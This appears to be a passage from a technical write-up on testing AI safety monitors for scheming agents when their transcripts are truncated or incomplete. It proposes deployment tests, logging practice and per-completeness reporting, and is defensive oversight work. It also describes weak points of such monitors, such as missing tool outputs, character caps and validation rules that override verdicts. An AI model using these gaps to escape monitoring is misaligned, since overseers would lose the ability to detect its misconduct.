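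Other tests of safety monitors leave out the same material every time. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) removes the agent's private reasoning from every transcript because outside monitors often lack it. Its results apply to monitors that never see this reasoning, but they don't show how those monitors perform when a tool output is also missing.

### Tests in deployment

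Operators change their logging software after deploying a monitor, so they should repeat the test on ordinary traffic. They can take a session the monitor has already reviewed in full, make a known cut in a copy, and send the copy through the same pipeline. Software has to withdraw any resulting alert before it reaches the reviewers. If the monitor approves actions before they run, a second instance should read the cut copy so that the verdict on the copy never affects the real action.

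Most of the test can use ordinary traffic, even though it contains few violations, because a clearance after a decisive cut is unsupported even when the session is innocent. The operator can therefore measure all four rates on innocent sessions, although the only verdict changes will be false alarms. Measuring how many real violations the monitor misses still requires staged attacks.

For each review, the operator should store the exact text the monitor received, the manifest, the model and prompt versions, and the monitor's raw reply with its stop reason.

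If code can change the monitor's verdict, the log should also keep both the original and final verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a fact-checking system wrongly appeared unable to decide. The model had declined to answer in only 15 of them, and in the other 18 a validation rule had overridden its verdict. Across ten models, such rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. A rule that withholds "clear" when evidence is missing could have the same fault, and without the original verdict the operator would blame the monitor for the needless abstentions.

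Failed replies from the monitor need their own label. In the tests of monitors for scheming, a refusal or an unreadable answer counted as a 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. That works in an experiment, but in a deployment log, a monitor that had stopped working would appear to be rating every transcript as moderately suspicious.

Finally, the operator should report results separately by how much of the record the monitor received, because an overall miss rate can hide poor performance on truncated records. For example, if a monitor misses 5% of violations in complete records and 55% in truncated ones, and a tenth of the violations are in truncated records, its overall miss rate is only 10%.

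A monitor may receive only a small part of a long transcript. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* describes a judge that Huawei uses on its agent platform. The judge's input is limited to 50,000 characters, but the longest test session had 360,899, so the judge could receive at most 14% of it. With GPT-5-mini as the model, the judge reported a problem in 43 of the 44 sessions in the set that included this one. All 44 had failed, however, so a judge that always reported a problem would have scored higher. The main results also combine long sessions with ones that fit the limit.

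The share of characters that reached the monitor is only a rough guide to how much of the evidence it received. Huawei's software keeps more of the steps that look like errors, so 14% of a session may contain most of the evidence for finding a failure. But 99% of a session can be too little for a safety monitor if the missing 1% is the user's instructions. The report should therefore also give the share of user messages, tool calls and tool outputs that reached the monitor.
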